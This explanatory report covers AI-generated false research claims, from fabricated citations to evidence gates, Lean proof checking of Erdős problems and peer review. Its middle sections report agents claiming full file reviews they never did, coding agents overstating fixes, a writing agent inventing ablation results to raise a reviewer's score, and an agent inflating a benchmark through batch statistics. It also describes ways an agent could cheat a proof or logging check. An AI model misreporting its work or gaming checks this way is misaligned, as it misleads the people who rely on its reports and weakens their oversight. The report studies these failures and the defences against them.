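An invented reference is one of the easiest false claims to check, because a reader only has to find out whether the cited work exists. Maxim Topaz and colleagues (2026) looked for such references in 2.5 million papers for *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in The Lancet. The papers appeared between January 2023 and February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical journals. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 4,046 of the 97.1 million references they checked were fabricated, or about one in 24,000.

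Few medical papers contain fabricated references, but the share has risen quickly. It was one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, though in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

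Topaz and colleagues looked up each reference's PubMed identifier and compared the record with the citation. If the two didn't match, they searched for the title in four databases and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them listed it. They excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper may well have no identifier, so the audit probably missed many fabricated references. Its precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it counted as fabricated may be real.

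Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a much higher rate by searching for the titles of 111 million references from four archives, whether or not the references had an identifier. Such a search misses some real works, so the researchers measured how far the share of missing titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, roughly 20 times the rate that the Lancet figures imply for late 2025. The researchers estimated 146,932 invented references across the four archives in 2025.

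Part of that excess could be real but unlisted works, if authors now cite more of them. Neither study shows that a language model invented any particular reference, but Zhao and colleagues found more missing titles in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of a language model. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

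Automatic checkers can help, but they raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had errors such as a wrong title or author. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 correct ones. At the same rates, if 27 of 10,000 references were invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimated, it would flag about 26 invented references and more than 5,000 real ones. It would pass about 4,900 references, only about one of them invented, so a person would have roughly half as many to look up.

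A citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented title, and Zhao and colleagues consider it more common. A database can confirm that the paper exists, but someone has to read it to check that it supports the claim.

### Reports of work that never happened

Agents also claim to have finished work that they left incomplete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to vet a collection of mathematical proofs or audit the security of a billing service. Each model could handle the text of all the files in a set at once. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Smyth and colleagues then checked the logs to see which files each agent had read, leniently counting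 a file as read if the agent had been shown even one line unique to it.

In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It claimed to have covered everything in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. Even if the agent had claimed a full review in all 366 runs where it read every file, more than half of such claims (409 of 775) would be false. That share is a false discovery rate, though for a much simpler claim than a research finding. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

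Every model produced misleading reports. The share of incomplete reviews that hid or denied the gap ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A program could have caught the false claims about unread files from the logs alone, without judging the quality of the review.

False reports are also common in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between software developers and agents. In 37% of them, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they could support. They also studied 339 claims that the agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database that was missing its tables. It had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every command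 it was meant to run. The user found out only after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

A research paper can report results from an experiment that was never run. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*) built a system that starts from a published machine-learning paper and its code, looks for an improvement, runs experiments and writes a new paper. During development, an AI reviewer commented on the drafts. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes, the writing agent often made up the results, and the review score then went up.

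Miyai and colleagues didn't measure how often reviewers are fooled, but they point out that reviewers who see only the text cannot detect invented numbers and claims. Someone has to open the result files. When the researchers did, they found more invented numbers and claims in two drafts with review scores of 6.25 and 6.5 than in a draft that had scored 6.

To stop the writing agent from inventing data, they told it not to and gave it a clear, detailed summary of every experiment run. The summary mattered more, because without enough real results the agent kept inventing them despite the instruction. Even with both measures, at least two of the three final papers described extra experiments that never took place.

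The system stopped citing papers that don't exist once it had to retrieve every new reference from a scholarly database. It still cited real papers in the wrong context, partly because it had read only their abstracts.

### How an evidence gate works

An evidence gate blocks a claim unless a program can find the records that the work should have left behind. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes a gate for machine-learning experiments that works in four steps:

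1. **Contract.** Before any code runs, an agent lists what must exist if the task succeeds: an identifier for the run, named output files, a "finished" status and, for some tasks, an acceptable range for each metric. Three AI agents review the list and reject it if a field is missing or contains a placeholder such as "TBD".
2. **Execution.** The code runs in an isolated environment and saves its results in MLflow, an open-source program for tracking experiments.
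3. **Query.** A fixed program searches MLflow for the run, confirms that it finished, looks for every file on the list and compares any required metrics with their ranges.
4. **Promotion or refusal.** If everything is there, the claim goes into the report. Otherwise the system tries to repair whatever failed, at most twice per stage, and then refuses the claim.

The query involves no language model, so it can't share the mistakes of the model that produced the claim.

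However, the query compares the recorded metric with the range in the contract, not with the number in the report. Chen gives the example of a report that claims 94.3% accuracy when the results file contains 76.2%. The query would stop this claim only if the contract required accuracy above 76.2%.

The agent must also be unable to falsify the records. Chen calls the gate tamper-resistant because nobody can get a valid run identifier without logging a run. But an agent that writes the experiment's code also decides what that code logs, so it could log a number it never measured.

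### EviBound on eight tasks

Chen compared three versions of the system on eight short tasks, such as training a small image model or saving a chart. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind today's models, and ran each task once.

| Version | Outcome on eight tasks | "Hallucination rate" reported |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking the agent to criticise its own work, no gates | 8 claimed as successes, 0 verified | 100% |
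| Query after execution only | 5 or 6 verified (the paper gives both numbers), 2 refused for missing evidence | 25% |
| Contract review and query | 7 verified, 1 refused before execution | 0% |

The result for the prompt-only agent is ambiguous because logging was optional in that version. The agent could have completed a task without leaving a record for the query to find, so any of the eight claims without evidence could still be true.

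The 25% hallucination rate for the second version is misleading. Chen defines a hallucination as a task that the system marks as verified when the evidence is missing. In both counted cases, the system queried for the evidence, found it missing and refused the claim, so by that definition the rate should be zero. Reviewing the contract first did help in another way, since both tasks succeeded once the agent had corrected their contracts. But it also led the full system to refuse a chart-export task that the second version had completed.

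The 0% for the full system is close to guaranteed, because the gate and the final score use essentially the same query. Chen argues that one run per task is enough, since a run identifier either exists or doesn't. The query gives the same answer every time, but the agent may behave differently on the next attempt, and eight tasks are too few to show how often. A system that failed on 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 6% of the time. The experiment shows that a gate can work and that it adds little running time (26 minutes in total, compared with 24), but it doesn't measure how many false research findings a gate would stop.

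### Fixed code and human gates

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with a different set of safeguards. The researchers ran 280 complete social-science studies with AI agents, 200 of them in the main comparison. Half of those 200 used their system, HLER, in which a language model proposes questions, criticises research designs and writes the paper. Fixed R code prepares the data and computes the estimates, so the model can't change either step.

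HLER also has three human gates, at which a person chooses the research question, approves the strategy for identifying a causal effect, and decides whether to publish. The person makes the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates, much as in preregistration. In the other 100 runs, the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote its own code for the data and estimates, and each stage led automatically to the next.

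Three experts judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the design could distinguish a causal effect from other explanations, and whether the text matched the results and cited real sources. A run counted as a critical failure if its final output had a serious defect on any of these points.

| Dataset | HLER | No gates or fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank (health data on about 500,000 people) | 12% | 64% |
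| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 16% | 72% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 20% | 64% |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty Liaoning | 16% | 88% |
| All runs | 16% | 72% |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. Invented references or facts were the main fault in 21 of the unconstrained runs and 3 of the HLER runs. Conclusions that didn't match the results were the main fault in 18 of the unconstrained runs and 3 of the HLER runs.

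Zhu and colleagues had predicted that HLER would help most with data unlike anything in the model's training. The improvement was largest for the Qing registers, which appear in only two PubMed records, while each of the other datasets appears in thousands. But each percentage in the table's dataset rows comes from just 25 runs, so the difference between the largest and smallest improvements could be due to chance. The pattern also doesn't hold among the other three datasets, where the one with the fewest PubMed records had the smallest improvement.

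The remaining 80 runs tested the two safeguards separately on the two modern Chinese surveys, with 20 runs per combination. The failure rate was 20% with both safeguards, 35% with fixed code alone, 45% with human gates alone and 70% with neither. Averaged across runs with and without the other safeguard, fixed code lowered the failure rate by 30 percentage points and human gates lowered it by 20. The effect of fixed code is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01), but with so few runs, the effect of human gates could be (p is about 0.1). Despite the paper's title, the evidence for fixed code is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for human attention.

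It isn't clear how the fixed code helped. Data-processing errors were the main fault in only one run of each version in the main experiment, so the model's own code seldom failed in an obvious way. Fixed code may have reduced other faults instead, for example by giving the writing agent reliable results to describe. Each failed run was also labelled with only one main fault, so coding errors could have gone uncounted in runs that had a more serious problem.

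### How withheld runs changed the count

HLER's 16% depends on Zhu and colleagues counting a study as a success when a person refused to publish it because of a design flaw. They reasoned that the system had contained the failure. The unconstrained version had no way to reject a study, so all of its flawed studies counted against it.

The experts found that 35 of the 100 HLER runs failed on identification, meaning that the design couldn't support a causal claim, but only 16 runs counted as failures of any kind. At least 19 runs therefore failed on identification without counting as failures, presumably because a person had withheld them.

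The paper doesn't give the number of studies withheld, so readers can't tell what share of the released ones are flawed. The other scores allow a rough estimate, assuming people withheld only flawed studies. Besides the 35 runs that failed on identification, 17 failed on feasibility and 22 on consistency. If these failures were all among the same 35 runs, people withheld 19 studies and released 81, of which 16 (20%) were flawed. If no run failed on more than one point, they withheld 58 and released 42, of which 16 (38%) were flawed. The lower estimate is more likely, because the same runs tended to fail on several points in the unconstrained version.

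| What counts as a failure | HLER | No gates or fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed studies released, as a share of all runs | 16% | 72% |
| Flawed studies released, as a share of released studies | About 20% to 38% | 72% |
| All flawed studies, released or withheld | At least 35% | 72% |

HLER does better on every measure, but its advantage is smaller when the withheld runs are treated differently. None of these figures is a false discovery rate, because a study can meet all three criteria and reach a false conclusion by chance, or fail one and happen to be right.

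Zhu and colleagues were also testing their own system. They fixed the design and scoring rules before collecting data, and they didn't tell the expert reviewers which version had produced a study. But only HLER could produce a record of a human refusal, so the reviewers could have recognised those runs. The scoring criteria also closely matched what the gates were meant to enforce.

The unconstrained version received no human attention, and Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long people spent at HLER's gates. The experiment therefore can't show whether three gates work better than one careful review at the end. AI approval agents also ran at the gates, so the people there may not account for all of the improvement.

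### A real log of a badly designed study

Evidence gates work best against claims that have no evidence at all. Suppose that 9 of the 45 false findings in the worked example came from experiments that were never run, and a perfect gate blocked all nine. The false discovery rate would fall from 36% to 31%. The gate would pass the other 36 false findings because they came from real runs and outputs. It would also pass GPT-6-Luna's false effects in the simulated trials, because the agent had actually run the regressions that produced them.

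Jr. AI Scientist produced a clear example of a real result from an invalid test. One task was to detect images from categories outside a given list. The standard test code processes images in batches that contain either only listed categories or only unlisted ones. The agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the whole batch. Because every image in a batch had the same right answer, those statistics contained information about that answer, which raised the measured performance.

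An expert would see at once that this gain is false. A gate like EviBound's would pass it, because the run finished, all the required files exist and the metric is in the right range. The contract could require mixed batches, but only if whoever wrote it had already thought of the problem.

Physical evidence can mislead in the same way. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues recount that later scrutiny of how it identified them raised doubts about what counted as a success. The lab had produced real samples, and the dispute was about which compounds they were.

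No query can establish that a study's design is sound, except in formal proof, where a program can check the claim itself. But fixed code can test for some known flaws. In one HLER run, the agents compared rural and urban residents to measure whether a rural health-insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation. The comparison makes sense only if the two groups followed similar trends before the scheme began. The fixed code tested this, and the trends differed (p < 0.001). In early drafts, the AI played down the problem and suggested restricting the sample. The study stopped only when a person refused to publish it.

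Finding other flaws requires knowledge of the subject. Another HLER run used an advanced machine-learning method to study whether urban employee insurance leads older people in China to use more outpatient care. People often moved onto this insurance when they retired, and some retired because their health had worsened, so illness could explain both the insurance and the extra care. The code ran correctly and the log was complete. After this objection came up in review, the final paper reported an association instead of an effect.

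## What mathematics shows about strong verification

A complete proof contains all the evidence for its claim, so a competent reader can tell whether the claim is true without repeating an experiment or trusting a log. Mathematics is therefore one of the few fields where researchers can count how many plausible results are false.

### A sweep of 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems were marked open. That label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

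In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini, on 700 problems marked open. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A model verifier passed 212 of the proofs, and people gave 200 of those a definite grade. Only 27 candidates reached expert review.

| Stage | Number | Share of graded proofs |
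|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | – |
| Proofs passed by the model verifier | 212 | – |
| Proofs graded correct or flawed | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |
| Meaningfully correct and new | 4 | 2% |

A proof is technically correct if the argument is valid for some reading of the problem as written, and meaningfully correct if it also answers the question Erdős intended. The paper's abstract still lists five new solutions and eight old ones, but its sections list four new and nine old.

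The false discovery rate among the proofs that passed the verifier depends on what counts as a discovery. The rate is 68.5% if a proof only has to be valid, 93.5% if it also has to answer Erdős's question, and 98% if the answer also has to be new.

The verifier may still have been a fairly good filter. If Aletheia had no sound proof for any of the 488 problems that dropped out, the verifier passed a flawed proof for 137 of the 625 problems without a sound proof, or 22%. That is close to the 20% of false findings that the strong check in the report's first table lets through. If some of the 488 did have sound proofs, the verifier did worse. Most of what it passed was flawed because Aletheia seldom produced a sound proof.

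*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. People had already solved nine of those 13 problems, and the 700 vary greatly in difficulty.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed proofs and left 63, but 50 of those 63 (79%) would still not have answered the intended question.

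Such a miss can be hard to notice. In Erdős problem 75, for example, the goal is to find an infinite graph, a network of points and links, that needs uncountably many colours if linked points must differ in colour, even though every large finite part of it contains many points with no links among them. Aletheia solved the problem as listed by applying a published theorem. Feng and colleagues then learned from outside experts that Erdős had intended a different problem. He had left out a limit on the size of the graph when he stated the problem in a 1995 paper, and the website had copied his wording accurately.

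The graders also had to decide which errors mattered. For problem 652, Aletheia cited a 1992 theorem that nobody on the team could find. A similar theorem from 1998 had different exponents, and the argument worked once people substituted them. Feng and colleagues counted the solution as correct, though a formal checker would have rejected it until someone made that change.

### How Lean checks a proof

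Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first states that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The proof supplies k = m + n and shows that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Each step must follow from Lean's axioms, a definition or something already proved, often in Mathlib, a large shared library.

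A program called the kernel checks the finished proof. A language model can find the proof by any method, including guessing, searching or copying, because the kernel checks only the result. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions.

An agent could still try to cheat the software around the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how they prevent this with Comparator, a checking program from the organisation that develops Lean. The agent works in one isolated container, and only the text of its proof leaves. Comparator compiles that text in another container and applies several tests:

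- The theorem must be identical to a trusted copy of the statement, so the agent can't prove an easier lookalike.
- Every definition that the statement uses must also match, so the agent can't redefine a term to make the theorem trivial.
- The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out "sorry", a placeholder that Lean allows in unfinished proofs.
- The kernel must check the whole proof again from scratch, in case the agent switched off checking in its own copy.

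The user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment. An evidence gate for experiments requires much more trust, because an agent that writes its own logging code can record a number it never measured. In Lean, the proof is itself the evidence, and these checks reject fake proofs.

### What Lean leaves to people

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author had in mind. Lean, for example, defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a statement with a subtraction may be provable for a reason nobody intended.

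Adamczewski and Bloom recount that Tsoukalas and others ran a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. Whether a fifth was settled depends on which meaning of "density" Erdős had in mind. The other two remained open because the agent had settled only some of the parts or a variant.

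In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call the worst outcome "a valid but wrong theorem", because every hour spent proving it is wasted. Their system for translating research papers into Lean uses a separate AI reviewer to compare each formal statement with the original before other agents start on the proofs. The reviewer can report a mismatch but can't edit anything. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two papers, but people had to supply the target statements.

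Lean also can't tell whether a result is new. Erdős problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficient C(k), the number of ways to choose k items from 2k, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem asks whether only finitely many pairs of sets of these numbers, with no number in common, have the same product. Aletheia found infinitely many. For every k from 3 upwards:

C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

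With k = 3, this becomes C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), so the left side is 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 times C(49), and the right side is 6 × 924 = 5,544 times C(49).

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro also solved the problem, together with Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the problem was on a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. A forum commenter had called it "too easy". The solution was correct, and the only false claim was that the problem had been open.

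GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle did better on problem 728, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Kevin Barreto, who was operating the two systems, announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026. But the website's wording of the problem was vague, and the mathematicians on its forum decided the proof was only a partial result. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to adapt its argument to the version the mathematicians had agreed on, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof that the gap can reach any chosen multiple of log n.

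A forum member with a strong record of finding old solutions searched the literature for one to Erdős Problem 728 and found none. Sothanaphan calls 728 the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. The result was new but close to existing work. Carl Pomerance, whose earlier papers use a similar strategy, soon extended his own method and got slightly stronger results.

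Lean had accepted both of Barreto's proofs, so people had to judge which one answered the question and whether anyone had answered it before. For problem 397, the judgement about earlier answers changed the outcome.

Earlier solutions can be hard to find. The answer to problem 1089 was in a remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. The answer to problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős himself had published with a colleague before he posed the problem. After Feng and colleagues posted their paper, a reader noticed that their solution to part of problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had left on another problem's page, and they reclassified the solution as a rediscovery.

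According to the logs, Aletheia hadn't opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in its training data. For older sources, checking the logs can't rule out that the model learned the solution in training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

### Research proofs graded by referees

Most research proofs are written in prose, and checking them requires experts. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, was open to anyone and had no formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

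*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round, in which the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty referees then graded 39 solutions, with two or three referees per solution, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that the referee would trust another mathematician to fix any gap without a further check.

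Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but that figure takes the best of four attempts, so it overstates how reliable any one system is. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven problems basically right, depending on how one counts borderline cases. About 30% to 40% of its proofs fell short.

The referees often found proofs that worked out routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. A reader who judges a proof by how careful most of its lines are would trust these proofs too much. Several solutions to one problem also reused the wording and even the labels of an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. A correct proof couldn't fail for bad citations alone, so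 the pass rate doesn't measure attribution.

Models that read prose proofs can miss errors that people catch. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), model graders gave credit for two Olympiad proofs that the official graders scored one out of seven.

### When only formal proofs count

FrontierMath Erdős checks proofs without referees. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems, picking those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and Comparator checked the result.

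A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. One of the two problems Astra resolved was problem 126, which asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this number grows at least as fast as log n, and Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n.

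Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405. The other 65 attempts ended without an accepted proof, so the failure rate was about 97%. Barring errors in the checking software, none of the accepted proofs was invalid, so a mathematician who read only those would lose no time on wrong ones.

People still had to check the statements. Volunteers and researchers had already written 50 of them for a public library. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each one. An overlooked solution was also less likely than in the sweep, because the problems were well known and mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades.

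Because of this strictness, the benchmark's scores may substantially underestimate what the models can do. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because Mathlib lacks a standard theorem that the argument relies on. The benchmark counts that as a failure.

### Progress since the sweep

The sweep's 6.5% figure is for one agent at the start of 2026, and AI mathematics has advanced a lot since then. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known problems. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof, with a Lean version, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force.

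With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra raised its total on FrontierMath Erdős to five solved problems. The five included a disproof of a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, and a proof of the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture. These attempts cost more than $220,000.

None of this gives a current error rate. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so the share of attempts that succeed is unknown. Today's systems would very probably produce a smaller share of flawed proofs on the same 700 problems. Better reasoning would help less with vague wording and forgotten papers, which accounted for 59 of the 63 technically correct proofs.

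### What empirical research lacks

When a check's false positive rate is near zero, the base rate of true claims has almost no effect on the false discovery rate. Suppose that only 3% of candidate claims are true. A statistical test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power would give a false discovery rate of about 67%, while a formal check would keep it near zero. With a formal check, repeated attempts don't lead to false findings either. Astra made 172 attempts in total on 56 conjectures that it never resolved, and none produced an accepted proof. An agent that tried 172 specifications on data with no effect would probably have found a statistically significant result.

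An empirical paper also depends on facts outside its text. A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but someone reading a regression has to trust that the data exist, that the sample represents the population and that no hidden factor explains the result. Rerunning the code can't confirm any of this, and a replication can be wrong too.

Empirical claims are also harder to state precisely than mathematical ones. Erdős had stated problem 75 correctly in two other papers, so reviewers could compare the faulty version with those. The claim that immigration reduces support for the welfare state has no authoritative version, and in the persona experiment two reasonable measures of immigration tended to produce opposite results.

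## Adversarial review by people and models

Most research claims come without a complete proof, so someone has to look for their flaws. In adversarial review, a person or a model has that job. The result depends on who attacks the claim, what material they can see, and who decides whether an objection is right.

### How an attack works

Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, paired models from two companies on a problem in economic theory, how to design payments that discourage instructors from inflating grades. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results and wrote the proofs. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, had instructions to break each result. Koren then checked the algebra behind each objection, and simulations tested the claims.

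Koren's rule was to treat every objection as "a lead, not a verdict". Sound objections gave a counterexample or identified a specific step that didn't follow. False alarms were also recognisable, because Codex flagged standard conventions as errors, objected to results that were as general as they needed to be, or overinterpreted degenerate cases. Koren reports that "a substantial fraction" of the objections were false alarms but didn't count them.

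One sound objection concerned Claude's claim that the payments could cancel out, so that the university would spend nothing overall. Each instructor's payment has two parts. One part, −β log s, removes the benefit of attracting students with high grades, where s is the course's share of enrolment and β is how much the instructor values enrolment. The other part, h, may depend only on the other instructors' grades. With two instructors who give average grades G₁ and G₂, the payments cancel out only if:

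h₁(G₂) + h₂(G₁) = β log s₁ + β log s₂

Differentiating both sides with respect to G₁ and then G₂ shows that the claim is false. The left side becomes zero because neither of its terms contains both grades. In Koren's model, the right side becomes 2βη²s₁s₂, where η is how strongly students respond to grades, and this is nonzero if students respond at all. Anyone who can differentiate can confirm this without trusting Codex.

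Codex also overturned two other claims. A small counterexample showed that a grade adjustment removed a bad incentive on average but not in every sample, and a special construction that Claude had called necessary turned out to be unnecessary. All three errors were plausible enough that whoever made them could reread the work carefully and still miss them.

Under Koren's protocol, a claim that survives attempts to refute it goes into the paper with a record of those attempts. Otherwise, it is either repaired and challenged again or added to a list of open questions. In a larger version with several agents, a reviewer agent could also reject a whole line of work. It rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grading because an instructor who always reported the same grade would have scored better than an honest one.

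This example covers one problem and one pair of models, so it shows that such attacks can catch real errors but not how often they do. A claim that survives has been tested only against the attacks the critic thought to make.

### Assigned critics and real opponents

Codex was assigned to attack the claim whether or not the claim was wrong. The human equivalent is a devil's advocate, who argues against a group's view without necessarily disagreeing with it. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed with their group. Real dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three versions of devil's advocate they tested. They didn't measure how many false claims each kind of critic caught.

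In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who hold opposing views design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each side. In one such project, published in *Nature* in 2025, supporters of two theories of consciousness committed to predictions that a neutral team then tested on 256 people. The results challenged central predictions of both theories. Agreeing on the test beforehand makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away, but the collaboration takes far more effort than a review and works only where there are two organised camps.

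Ordinary peer review relies on assigned critics, and trials with planted errors show how much they miss. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. The researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the other two.

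Suppose each false finding in the worked example rests on one such error, and a reviewer catches 29% of these errors without rejecting any true findings. The false discovery rate would fall only from 36% to 29%. If all the errors were equally hard to find, three independent reviewers would together catch about 64% of them and lower the rate to 17%. But some errors are much easier to find than others. Reviewers caught biased randomisation most often in all three papers, so a second or third reviewer will often repeat the first one's objection.

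*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial that randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. Both trained groups found more major errors at first, but the advantage had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Because every paper in the trial had major errors, the trial can't show whether training would also have made reviewers reject more sound papers. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

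Hiding the authors' names didn't help either. In a 1998 study by Fiona Godlee and colleagues, 221 reviewers found an average of two of the eight errors planted in a paper, whether or not they knew who had written it. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

### Twelve AI reviewers and 357 planted errors

AI reviewers can find more planted errors than those human reviewers did, though the errors and papers were different. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the models' training data.

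Each paper came in four versions. One was the original, and each of the other three had up to four planted errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the description of a cited source, and one general error, such as a contradiction between the methods and results. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a flipped sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Three models from different companies then judged whether each review had identified each error.

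The table gives the share of errors found. Some reviewers received a one-sentence request for a referee report, while others received 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7, could run code and download papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with programs that check equations and calculations.

| Reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
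|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% |
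| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Its own | 40.7% | Not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Its own | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found more than five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found almost no errors, even in machine-learning papers. It may have learned to imitate reviews without learning to find errors.

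Claude Code's results also depended on its instructions. It had the same tools in both versions, but on the astrophysics papers it wrote no code when given the one-sentence request. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 91% of the numerical errors in those papers.

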